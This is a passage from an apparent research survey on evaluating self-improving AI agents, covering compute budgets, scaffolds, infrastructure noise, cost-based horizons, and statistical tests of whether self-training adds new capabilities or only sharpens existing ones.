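| The same three, choice by the example tests | 453 |

The last three rows use identical programs, so the models' programming skill is the same in all of them. They differ only in how the agent picks a program, which changes the score by 15 points. Asking the model to choose scored worse than making a single attempt, mainly because the model often returned no usable choice and the agent then submitted nothing. A one-line fix recovered 61 submissions at no extra cost.

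Self-modifying agents find just this kind of repair. An agent that stopped discarding its own correct answers would gain 12 points here. Its builder could fairly report that as an improvement in the scaffold at equal compute, but it would be misleading to call the agent a better programmer.

Choosing programs with example tests was 12% to 49% cheaper than having the model choose, depending on the model. Generating two programs worked nearly as well as generating three, so most of the benefit came from the second attempt.

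Cost changes the picture again. In mathematics, Yang and colleagues compared the cheap models with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once:

| Model and method | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, criticism and revision | 80.0% | $0.096 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three answers and a choice | 86.7% | $0.176 |

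DeepSeek's model gained 10 points from the larger budget, but at that budget it cost more than the stronger model and still solved fewer problems. Each method was run only once on 60 problems, so the gain amounts to six problems and could be partly luck.

The result was reversed on programming tasks. DeepSeek's model solved 99% of them in one attempt for about a cent each, and Opus 5.5 solved 93% for about three cents each. GLM-5, another of the cheap models, rose from 66% to 81% with a second program, at 21 cents a task. The 15-point gain is real, but anyone who could use DeepSeek's model would have no reason to pay for it, because that model scored higher for less money.

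Yang and colleagues also give a formula for when revision pays. If the first answer is correct with probability p, revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones. The score then changes by

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only when p is less than r/(r + d). Suppose an agent repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Revision adds 7.5 points if the agent starts at 50%, nothing at 80%, and costs 2.5 points at 90%. This is one reason why an edit that helped one model in the Darwin Gödel Machine might do little for a stronger one.

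Extra attempts are also less useful when the agent can't undo its actions. In the app workflows, an agent might send a message or make a payment, so it can't try three times and keep the best result. Instead, the researchers had the models write several plans and carry out one. The score of DeepSeek's model went from 48.7% to 51.2%, a difference of four tasks. When the model stopped to review its progress every two steps, its score fell to 34.4%. Much of this literature uses programming and mathematics, where a second try has no consequences, so extra compute probably looks more powerful there than it would in ordinary office work.

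### The machine under the agent

Compute also includes the computer on which the agent runs its programs, which papers rarely describe in detail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tests how much this computer affects scores. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ones, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of the computer.

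An agent in such a test works in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer. The container has a guaranteed amount of memory, and the system shuts it down if its memory use reaches a set limit. Anthropic had set the guaranteed amount and the limit to the same value, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official test was more lenient.

The engineers then ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from the strict one to no limit. Machine failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

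Raising resources to about three times the recommended level changed the score by no more than noise. The machine failed less often, but most of the runs this saved would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while machine failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was helping agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of statistics packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. If there isn't, the container runs out before the agent has written any of the solution, even though the task can be solved with a method that needs less memory.

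The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Over 227 problems with 10 attempts each, five times the memory added 1.54 points.

A study can avoid comparing scores from different machines by running both versions of its agent on the same one, but the gain can still depend on which machine it uses. An edit that makes the agent run a project's whole test suite after every change may raise scores on a large machine and lower them on a small one. Time limits can also affect the gain, because an agent that takes more steps is more likely to run out of time when the model responds slowly. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, though they did not measure the effect.

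Anthropic advises doubting any lead under 3 points when the scores come from different sources, unless the tests ran on matching machines. A six-point difference is far too small to explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, but it is large enough to account for the differences between several of the later systems.

In tests of AI research, the hardware can differ far more. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a contest to train a small language model quickly. Each run had eight Nvidia H200 processors, and the longest lasted eight days, or 1,536 processor-hours. Prime Intellect contrasts this with an OpenAI test that used a single H100 for less than a day, and an Anthropic test on a machine without such processors. An agent that can run 60 times as many experiments has 60 times as many chances to find an improvement or to get a good result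 by luck.

### Tokens, money, time and the cost of the search

Everyone in this debate can agree to equal budgets and still disagree about the unit.

Token counts are easy to collect and don't depend on prices or server load. They work well when both versions of an agent use the same model. They can mislead when the models differ, because a million output tokens cost Yang and colleagues $20 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.20 from DeepSeek's model. Token counts also leave out the cost of running tests and experiments.

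Cost in money covers all of this and is what a buyer cares about, but prices change for reasons unrelated to the agent. DeepSeek, for example, charges about half as much for the same run outside peak hours. A study that compares runs at equal cost should also report tokens, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

Elapsed time matters if someone is waiting for the result. Running three attempts in parallel costs the same as running them one after another but takes about a third of the time. An agent that reads its earlier patches has to make its attempts one after another. Comparing agents at equal time, unlike comparing them at equal cost, therefore favours those that run attempts in parallel.

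How to interpret METR's time horizons also depends on the choice of unit. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their horizons, part of the trend comes from "more and more lavish expenditure on compute". Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, answers that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen.

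These positions are closer than they look. If a person costs $100 an hour and a model costs 3% as much, a task at the model's horizon costs $3 for a model with a one-hour horizon and $36 for one with a twelve-hour horizon. Spending grows twelvefold while its share of the human cost stays the same. Redwood's figure is good evidence that long tasks remain affordable, but it doesn't show that the newer model would do better with the older model's $3, which a claim of improvement at equal compute requires. If the 3% is the price of an attempt, a success costs at least 6%, because half the attempts fail and someone also has to check which ones succeeded.

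The hardest cost to assign is that of the search. A developer pays for it once and can then use the finished agent any number of times. Let F be the cost of the search, g the gain in success rate over an equal-budget baseline, V the value of a solved task, and c any extra running cost per task. The search pays for itself after

n = F / (Vg − c)

tasks. If Vg is smaller than c, it never does.

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search cost F is $22,000. Suppose the starting agent, given three attempts and a mediocre checker, would solve 31% of tasks at the same running cost as the finished agent, which solves 50%. If a solved task is worth $50, the search pays for itself after about 2,300 tasks. If the true advantage were only 5 points, it would take 8,800 tasks. A large software company would get through that many quickly, so leaving out the search cost seems fair there. Someone who only wants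 a high score on a 500-task benchmark has spent an extra $44 per task, enough for about seven more attempts, which seem to cost about $6 each.

The number of later uses depends on how long the scaffold stays useful. If a new model makes it pointless within a month, later uses may never make up for the compute used in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is encouraging, but its Polyglot agent gained only about one point when it changed models. F should also include failed searches, which papers seldom mention.

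### When using compute well is the improvement

Builders of self-improving agents can reasonably reply that extra compute doesn't raise a score unless the agent uses it well. People also do better work when they try several approaches and check the results, and nobody calls that cheating. An agent that learns to use its compute on a second attempt instead of searching the wrong directory has learned something useful.

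In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each got 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train a language model. The GPU-hours an agent used had almost no correlation with its model's progress on benchmarks (−0.01) and a slightly negative one with how people rated the model (−0.21). Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each. Ten agents are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation, and the comparison doesn't show how well any one agent would have done with more or less compute. But it does show that agents differ enormously in what they get for their compute.

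*Infrathon* (2026) holds total GPU-hours fixed and varies how the agent divides them. The tasks are to write faster code for training and running AI models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 worked on six of them, either in one long run or in two or four short independent runs, keeping the best result. The long run won 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On the smallest pieces of code, the best of four short runs did slightly better on average.

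The long run did better than fresh attempts in 9 of 12 comparisons. If compute were all that mattered, dividing it up would make no difference, so this result supports the builders. In the long run, an agent can build on what it found earlier, which it can't do in a fresh attempt. But the evidence is modest. If both methods were equally good, one of them would win at least 9 of 12 comparisons about 15% of the time. The result also depended on the model. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did so on only three.

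The builders are right that using compute well is a capability, but a study still needs a baseline. An agent that scores higher on a larger budget may get more out of any given budget, or it may only have used more compute. To find out which, a study has to run the old and new agents at several budgets and plot each one's score against budget. If the new agent's curve is higher throughout, it uses compute better, as the builders claim. If its result lies further along the old agent's curve, the old agent would have scored as well with the same budget.

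Critics sometimes overlook that someone has to give the old agent a way to use a larger compute budget. A loop that tries three times and picks the best result is itself a change to the scaffold, even if it takes ten lines of code. If the self-modifying agent wrote those lines on its own, it deserves credit for them. But a person could have added them in an afternoon, and most readers want to know whether the search found anything beyond that. The fair baseline is therefore the old agent plus the simplest loop that can use the larger budget.

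### The budget at which people become the better buy

METR (2026) proposed a measure in July that builds cost into the result. The expenditure horizon of an agent is the budget at which the agent and human experts would make equal progress on the same problem. Below it the agent gets more for the money, and above it people do. If a(x) is the agent's progress for x dollars and h(x) is the human progress, the horizon is the budget X at which

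a(X) = h(X).

The two curves cross only if the agent's returns diminish faster than human returns do. METR uses apple picking to explain why they might. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks the apples there quickly and cheaply. Running it a second time doesn't double the harvest, because the apples it can reach are gone.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. By March 2026, contributors had cut the training time to 85.56 seconds. Two of the most active contributors told METR how long their improvements took, and METR's resulting estimate was about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR calls this figure highly uncertain.

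Six agent runs then started from the March record, each with a budget of about $10,000. People would be expected to gain about 4% for that money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to improve on the record, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

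As a made-up example, suppose that spending x dollars on an agent yields a gain of 1.5 × (1 − e^(−x/1000)) percent, which levels off at 1.5%, and that people gain 1% per $2,500. The curves cross at about $3,650. A sensible buyer would switch to people long before that, at about $1,320, where another dollar starts to buy more progress from people than from the agent. By then the agent has gained 1.1%, which people would have charged $2,750 for, so it has saved about $1,430. METR calls this the cost saving. It reflects the agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but is harder to estimate.

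On the same curve, if the human figure were wrong and people needed $5,000 for each 1%, the horizon would double to about $7,500, but the agent's gain at that point would hardly change (from 1.46% to 1.50%). The horizon in dollars is therefore uncertain, much more so than the limit of about 1.5%.

METR measures in money so that labour, tokens and experiments fit on one scale. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to powerful machines and used them wastefully. Counting only tokens would have missed most of this spending, and it would also miss the research compute of a whole laboratory. In a related note, METR (2026) grants that people usually measure human effort in time, but considers money more natural when agents and people share an axis.

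The measure also has weaknesses. It covers only agents working alone, while researchers mostly work alongside them. An agent looks worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, and better on one that its developer trained it on. The maintainer of the speedrun judged that about 70% of the changes made by the best models could go into the project.

Newer models may have no such horizon on some problems. *TasteVal* (2026) compares agents with human experts on machine-learning experiments, charging $119 an hour for people and $2.50 an hour for a processor. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the people and cost less at every budget tested, so the curves don't cross and the horizon has no definite value. These results don't contradict METR's, since Opus 5.5 is a later model and people had already worked on the speedrun for years. Human results also varied a lot in *TasteVal*,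 which makes the human curve uncertain.

The same comparison can test a claim of self-improvement if the unimproved agent takes the place of the people. If the two curves cross, the new scaffold stops giving an advantage at that budget. None of the studies of self-modifying agents described so far reports such a crossing point.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 provides an extreme case of the same model in two scaffolds. Its puzzles come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal by trying things. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with 30.2%, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored 1.5%.

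GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard scaffold and 99.9% in another called Provider Adapter. Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text it receives at each step. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other companies' models.

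The 37-point gap is larger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's total gain. Nobody calls it self-improvement, because OpenAI engineers wrote the features. If an agent had written them for itself, the same two scores would have looked like dramatic self-improvement, even though they would have been the same evidence about the model.

Two scores alone don't show how much of the gap between them came from extra compute. Better context handling could increase token use by letting the model play for longer, or reduce it by dropping old moves the model no longer needs. If the second scaffold reached 99.9% at the same cost as the Standard scaffold, almost all of the gap would be due to the better scaffold. If it cost ten times as much, the next step would be to give the Standard scaffold ten times the budget and see what it scores.

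The scores to compare when judging whether Astra is a better model than Opus 5 are Astra's 62.7% and Opus 5's 30.2%. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what a customer can get done with Astra and OpenAI's own tools. It leaves no room for a higher score on the benchmark, so any further improvement to that scaffold could show up only as a lower cost.

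## Does self-training reach new problems or only make known ones more reliable?

Extra attempts raise a score only while the model keeps making them, but self-training can make part of the gain permanent. For example, a model might write eight answers to each question and train on those that pass some filter. If it then produces an answer on its first attempt that used to take eight, the training has replaced the extra attempts.

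People disagree about whether self-training only sharpens abilities a model already has, or whether long or well-designed training also lets it solve problems previously out of its reach.

### The theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain why training a model on its own answers without outside feedback often raises scores, even though the model can't create information it doesn't already contain. They observe that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so training can bring out knowledge that is in the model but hard to reach by sampling.

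In their framework, a self-reward r(y|x) measures how certain the model is of response y to prompt x, and sharpening shifts probability towards responses with a high self-reward. One way to do this is to sample several responses to each prompt and train on the one with the highest self-reward. Another is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of rewarded responses. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, its ideal result is

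π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) × exp(r(y|x)/β),

where π is the probability of a response. The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of π_old. The formula then raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives three possible responses with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. With β = 0.25, the power is 5, and training changes the probabilities to 62%, 32% and 6%. This makes the model much more reliable if the first response is correct, but slightly worse if the second is. A response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards.

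Huang and colleagues prove that the sample-and-train method works well when the starting model gives good responses enough probability, a property called coverage. Reinforcement learning can work with less coverage if it explores deliberately.

This theory covers only feedback that comes from the model itself. A program that checks answers against a key brings in outside information, so the theory doesn't rule out new capabilities there. Examples from a stronger model bring in outside information too. Acikgoz and colleagues, who attribute their method's gains to sharpening, found that these examples helped further on complex tasks such as long conversations.

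### What it means when two pass@k curves cross

Researchers plot pass@k against k before and after training to see whether a model solves new problems or only solves known ones more reliably. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 70 problems and no chance of solving another 30. After training, it has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40.

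| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 30% |
| 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 32 | 68% | 60% |
| 256 | 70% | 60% |

The curves cross at about 19 attempts. With more attempts, the starting model solves more problems than the trained one, so training made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

A crossing doesn't rule out that training reached new problems, because it compares only how many problems each model solves. The 60 problems solved after training could include 5 new ones, with 15 old ones lost. Checking this requires a list of the problems each model solves.

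Curves that don't cross are also inconclusive. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. So a problem can look new after training because nobody sampled the starting model often enough.

### Evidence that training only sharpens

The best-known crossings come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model answers a question, a program checks the final answer, and training makes correct answers more likely. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

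In one experiment they trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 43. Most of the first-attempt improvement came in the first 150 steps, and most of the decline at 256 attempts came later.

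The lists of solved problems also suggest that training rarely reaches new problems. The starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a group of programming problems, the trained model solved one new problem and lost four. These samples are very small, but Yue and colleagues found across several model families and kinds of task that the starting model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts.

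Guessing could have inflated the AIME counts. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found a valid solution for five of six problems.

They conclude that starting models consistently overtake trained ones, but their figures are more mixed. Of the six models they trained, each with a different algorithm, three were still very slightly ahead of the starting model on the 821 problems at 256 attempts per problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six were ahead, by at most six problems. The results are good evidence that this kind of training does little to widen the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it always narrows that range.

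Later studies mostly agree that new reach is rare:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and on average it already had a 23.5% chance on each attempt.
- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains from training on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics.
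- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares 20 trained models with the models they started from. Much of the gain came from finishing an answer within the token limit, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they got more tokens. Most of the rest was reliability.
- *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests physics problems. Training rarely fixed what the starting model had never solved in 64 attempts, and neither more training nor a different reward changed this.

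Some reported crossings are too small to support a conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its crossing "the whole story", but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems, a difference of one problem.

### Evidence that training reaches new problems

The strongest evidence that training can reach new problems comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study in which the researchers could inspect every step of a solution. They tested 80 problems not used in training, at five levels of difficulty. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 8 of the 16 easiest, 1 of the next 16, and none of the remaining 48. Even with 1,024 attempts, it had practically no chance of completely solving the hard problems, but the trained model solved them reliably within 16 attempts.

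Reinforcement learning also overtook a simpler method, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, but only after a delay, so a short experiment could have missed the difference. Because the setting is artificial, the result shows that training can enable a model to solve new problems, but not how often this happens in practice.

*AuXSpec* (2026) tests a more practical task, in which a model writes formal conditions that a program must satisfy. The trained model stays ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256, by which point it had solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and the starting model 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't and missed only one that the starting model solved, which is too uneven a split to be luck.

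But the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points when the budget doubled from 128 to 256 attempts. If it kept shrinking by 2.4 points with each doubling, the curves would meet at roughly 5,000 attempts. The starting model could probably solve some of the 33 problems, but only very rarely.

The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares ordinary training with a curriculum of problems near the limit of what the model can already solve. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. This would help explain why extra training made no difference in the physics study, since a model learns little from problems on which it never earns a reward.

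All three results come from reinforcement learning that rewards success on the task. They are fairly good evidence that a model can learn to solve new problems when it has reliable feedback, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when it has to judge its own answers.

### An untrained model that seems to learn

Most of these comparisons depend on counting newly solved problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), for example, counts a problem as newly solved if the starting model failed all 256 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. Testing the same model twice can also produce newly solved problems by chance.

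Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how often that happens. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three rounds with 256 problems per round, and tested it before training and after each round with 128 attempts at every problem. They ran the same tests on a frozen control, an unchanged copy of the model. Any improvement in the control is measurement error.

They first tried the simplest method, comparing one answer per problem before and after. They used greedy answers, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text and so should give the same answer every time. Yet on 200 mathematics problems, the frozen model, which received no training, solved 6 that it had failed before and failed 9 that it had solved. A study without a frozen control could have reported that training made the model lose more problems than it gained.

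The errors came mostly from how the computer groups requests. Grouping them differently changes the rounding in the calculation, which can make the model choose a different word when two are almost equally likely. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 results changed between two tests, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time. On one geometry problem, the model's two responses were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but one gave the answer 180 and the other 120.

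To avoid this, Xu and colleagues judged each problem by the share of its 128 attempts that were correct. Once testing was under way, a problem counted as newly solved only if this share rose to about 59%, and as lost only if it fell below about 41%. In between, it kept its earlier status. Under this rule, the frozen model had no newly solved problems and one lost problem.

### Why two successes are not enough

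Hard problems need a different test, because a model can reach a new problem and still solve it only occasionally. Xu and colleagues tested a frozen model twice on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. In the first test, it failed all 128 attempts on 25 problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25. By the usual rule, the model had expanded into 28% of the problems it had not reached before, even though it received no training between the tests.

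The model solved each of the seven problems only once in 128 attempts. In one, it had to find a probability, and it usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, avoiding this error only once. After training on a stronger model's solutions, it solved the same problem in 49 of 128 attempts. The usual rule counts the problem as solved in both cases.

Requiring two successes removes all seven false expansions, but one comparison isn't enough to show that the error rate is zero. Xu and colleagues had tested the untrained model separately at the start of each experiment, which gave them 11 independent tests and 110 ways to choose one as "before" and another as "after". Across these comparisons, the false expansion rate was 17.6% with one success required and 5.8% with two. For one kind of self-training, the measured expansion rate with two successes required was 4.8%, no better than for the untrained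 model.

To see why the remedy fails, suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It fails all of the first 128 attempts 53% of the time, which makes the problem look unreachable. In the next 128 attempts, it succeeds at least once 47% of the time and at least twice 13% of the time. Requiring five successes reduced the measured error rate to 0.3%, but it would also hide small real gains.

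Xu and colleagues instead combined all 11 tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they then asked how likely the trained model's result would be if training had changed nothing. Suppose the untrained model never succeeded in 1,408 attempts and the trained model succeeded twice in 128. If all the attempts were equally likely to succeed, the chance that both successes fell among the last 128 would be

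(128/1536) × (127/1535) = 0.0069.

With Fisher's exact test, two successes give a p-value of 0.0069. This is low enough to pass a further correction for testing 60 problems at once, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. A single success gives 0.083, which is too high. If there were only one earlier test of 128 attempts to compare against, two successes would give 0.25, and the trained model would need seven to pass.

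Xu and colleagues checked the method by treating each of the 11 tests of the untrained model in turn as the "after" result, and it detected no improvement in any of them. Many studies already have repeated tests of the untrained model because each of their experiments starts with one. But four tests are too few, because the estimated error rate for the two-success rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four Xu and colleagues used.

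### Self-training against a stronger teacher

Xu and colleagues used this test to compare several sources of training examples. In one form of self-training, the model kept its answers that matched the answer key. In another, it wrote eight answers and kept those that agreed with the majority. A third form used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning.

They also included distillation, in which a model trains on answers from a stronger one, here gpt-oss-120b. Distillation was a positive control, a case where the researchers expected a real gain, rather than a form of self-improvement. If the test had shown no gain from distillation, the lack of much gain after self-training would have meant little.

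All the methods drew on the same training problems. The columns on the right count the AIME problems that improved, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 attempts:

| Source of training examples | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10) | Solved 1 to 5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher, three runs | +13.0 to +15.8 | 2 to 4 | 6 to 7 | 25 to 26 |
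| Own majority answers, three runs | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 17 |
| Own correct answers, one run | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote as reward, one run | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| No training | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, training on the teacher's examples improved results on 8 to 11 per run, while self-training improved results on 0 to 2. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

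The teacher also raised accuracy much more overall, which could explain its gains on the hard problems. To test this, Xu and colleagues estimated how much each method changed the odds of success on the 22 hard problems beyond its general effect. The teacher multiplied those odds by a further factor of about 7. They found no clear extra effect for majority-vote self-training.

On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the comparison is 5 improved problems against 2, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.35). Xu and colleagues therefore claim a difference only on rarely solved problems. They also state that no self-training method solved any of these ten more than once in 128 attempts. This seems inconsistent with their results, in which two self-training runs each improved one of the ten, because the test counts a problem as improved only if it is solved at least twice.

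### What self-training damaged

A model's average score can rise while it loses the ability to solve some problems. Xu and colleagues looked for such losses on 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, which they chose because the model solved them about half the time.

Training the model on its own correct answers raised its accuracy on these problems by 5.6 points. It learned 149 problems and lost 106. With majority-vote training, it learned 145 and lost 88. The frozen control, tested equally often, typically lost 8. In more than half of the real losses, the success rate fell by over 23 points, more than it changed on any problem in the frozen control.

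In one of the lost problems, the model converts 199 to the binary number 11000111 and counts its digits. It was right in 104 of 128 attempts before majority-vote training, but in only 8 afterward. It still converted the number correctly but then usually counted six ones instead of five. Another round of voting would reinforce the mistake, because most of the model's answers contain it.

A gain from training on correct answers looks much the same in reverse. In one problem, three children put their marbles into piles of ten, and the model has to find how many are left over. Before training, it could already add 239, 174 and 83 correctly, but it often got 500 instead of 496 and was right in only 24 of 128 attempts. After training, it was right in all 128.

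Counts of lost problems can also mislead when the token limit cuts off answers. The model that learned from the stronger teacher picked up its long-winded style, and after one round 65% of its answers hit the limit, up from 17%. It seemed to lose 177 problems, more than any other model, but accuracy among the answers it finished rose from 66% to 85%.

Results also varied between runs, as they did for agents with memory. On a subset of 175 problems, the model trained by majority vote learned to solve more problems than it forgot in one run, but forgot more than it learned in two others. Reinforcement learning with the majority vote was even less stable on the harder training problems, where the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in all three runs. In one of these runs, the votes became more accurate as the model broke down, so its agreement with itself gave no sign of the failure.

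These findings come from one model family and a short training run. Xu and colleagues trained only small adapters, which are extra weights added to an otherwise fixed model, for about 270 steps. Most of the training problems were much easier than AIME, so there was little reason to expect self-training to reach the hardest problems. The problems used to measure damage were probably in the model's original training data, so some of the losses may be memorised answers that the model no longer reproduces. The study is strong evidence about how to measure self-training, but it doesn't show that longer training on harder problems would fail.

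### What would count as a new capability

No number of failed attempts proves that a model could never solve a problem. A model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,408 failures, that upper bound falls to 0.2%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random text would eventually contain the right answer. A usable definition of a new capability therefore has to specify a maximum number of attempts.

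Yue and colleagues would count a problem as evidence of a new capability if the trained model solves it by valid reasoning and the starting model does not solve it in a realistic number of attempts, such as 1,024. The hard problems in the controlled study seem to meet this standard if the solutions are valid. The 33 problems in *AuXSpec* meet it only at a budget of 256 attempts.

A stricter version of the sharpening view counts a newly solved problem as a new capability only if the reasoning is also new. *What Outcome RL Buys* looks at 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved. In a random sample, nine of the ten new steps that a person confirmed also appeared in the starting models' answers. By this standard, most of those problems don't show a new capability, because training mainly combined steps the starting models could already produce.

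People who argue that training expands reach care about whether the model can now produce a complete solution in a practical number of attempts. Suppose a solution needs ten independent steps, and the starting model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would need about 500,000 attempts for a 95% chance of one complete solution. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds on 35% of its attempts. Training has only made each step more reliable, but that is enough to make a practically impossible problem fairly easy.

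The definition based on complete solutions seems more useful for judging self-improvement, since most new proofs and programs also consist of familiar steps. The stricter definition is better for asking whether a model has learned something that was not already in it.

The self-training that Xu and colleagues tested shows no clear new capability by either definition. Even the teacher's clearest gains on hard problems were on problems that the untrained model had solved between one and five times in 1,408 attempts, so those who see training as sharpening could call them gains in reliability. With that many attempts, only the ten problems that the untrained model never solved could show new reach, and ten are too few to settle the question.

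## An experiment that tells the explanations apart

An evaluator can separate the effects of the agent, the compute budget and the scoring rule by testing the old and new agents at both budgets and under both rules, always on the same held-out tasks, for a total of eight scores. Controlling for the scoring rule alone can't show how much of a gain came from the agent and how much from the budget.

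### Eight scores behind one reported gain

Suppose a company reports that its coding agent improved itself from 30% to 52%. Between the two measurements, the agent rewrote its scaffold, the company dropped some tests that had rejected correct repairs, and it raised the budget from $6 to $18 per task. An outside group then measures every combination:

| | Old rule, low budget | New rule, low budget | Old rule, high budget | New rule, high budget |
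|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 30% | 35% | 41% | 47% |
| New agent | 33% | 38% | 45% | 52% |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The group needs only four runs because it can score the saved outputs under both rules. It also gives the old agent a simple retry loop so that the agent can spend $18.

The agent did improve, as the company says, but by 3 to 5 points rather than 22. The old agent would have scored 47% under the new rule and with the larger budget, without any self-improvement. No held-out task influenced the choice of agent, so luck in that choice can't inflate the scores on those tasks. If the new agent had scored 57% on the tasks that guided its search, with the same rule and budget, the 5 points above its held-out score would come from luck, overfitting or easier tasks.

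*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also treats outside support, such as access to a teacher model, as a factor in performance. Varying that too would double the number of scores to sixteen, so giving both agents the same support is usually less work.

### Dividing 22 points among three changes

As with the two scoring rules for the ten-step task, each share depends on which change comes first. If the new agent replaces the old one before anything else changes, the score rises from 30% to 33%, so the agent gets 3 points. If it comes last, the score rises from 47% to 52% and the agent gets 5. Three changes can happen in six orders:

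| Order of the changes | Agent | Rule | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, rule, budget | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Agent, budget, rule | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Rule, agent, budget | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Rule, budget, agent | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Budget, agent, rule | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Budget, rule, agent | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Average | 3.8 | 5.8 | 12.3 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among members whose contributions depend on who else takes part. For the agent, it is

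(1/3) × 3 + (1/6) × 3 + (1/6) × 4 + (1/3) × 5 = 3.8.

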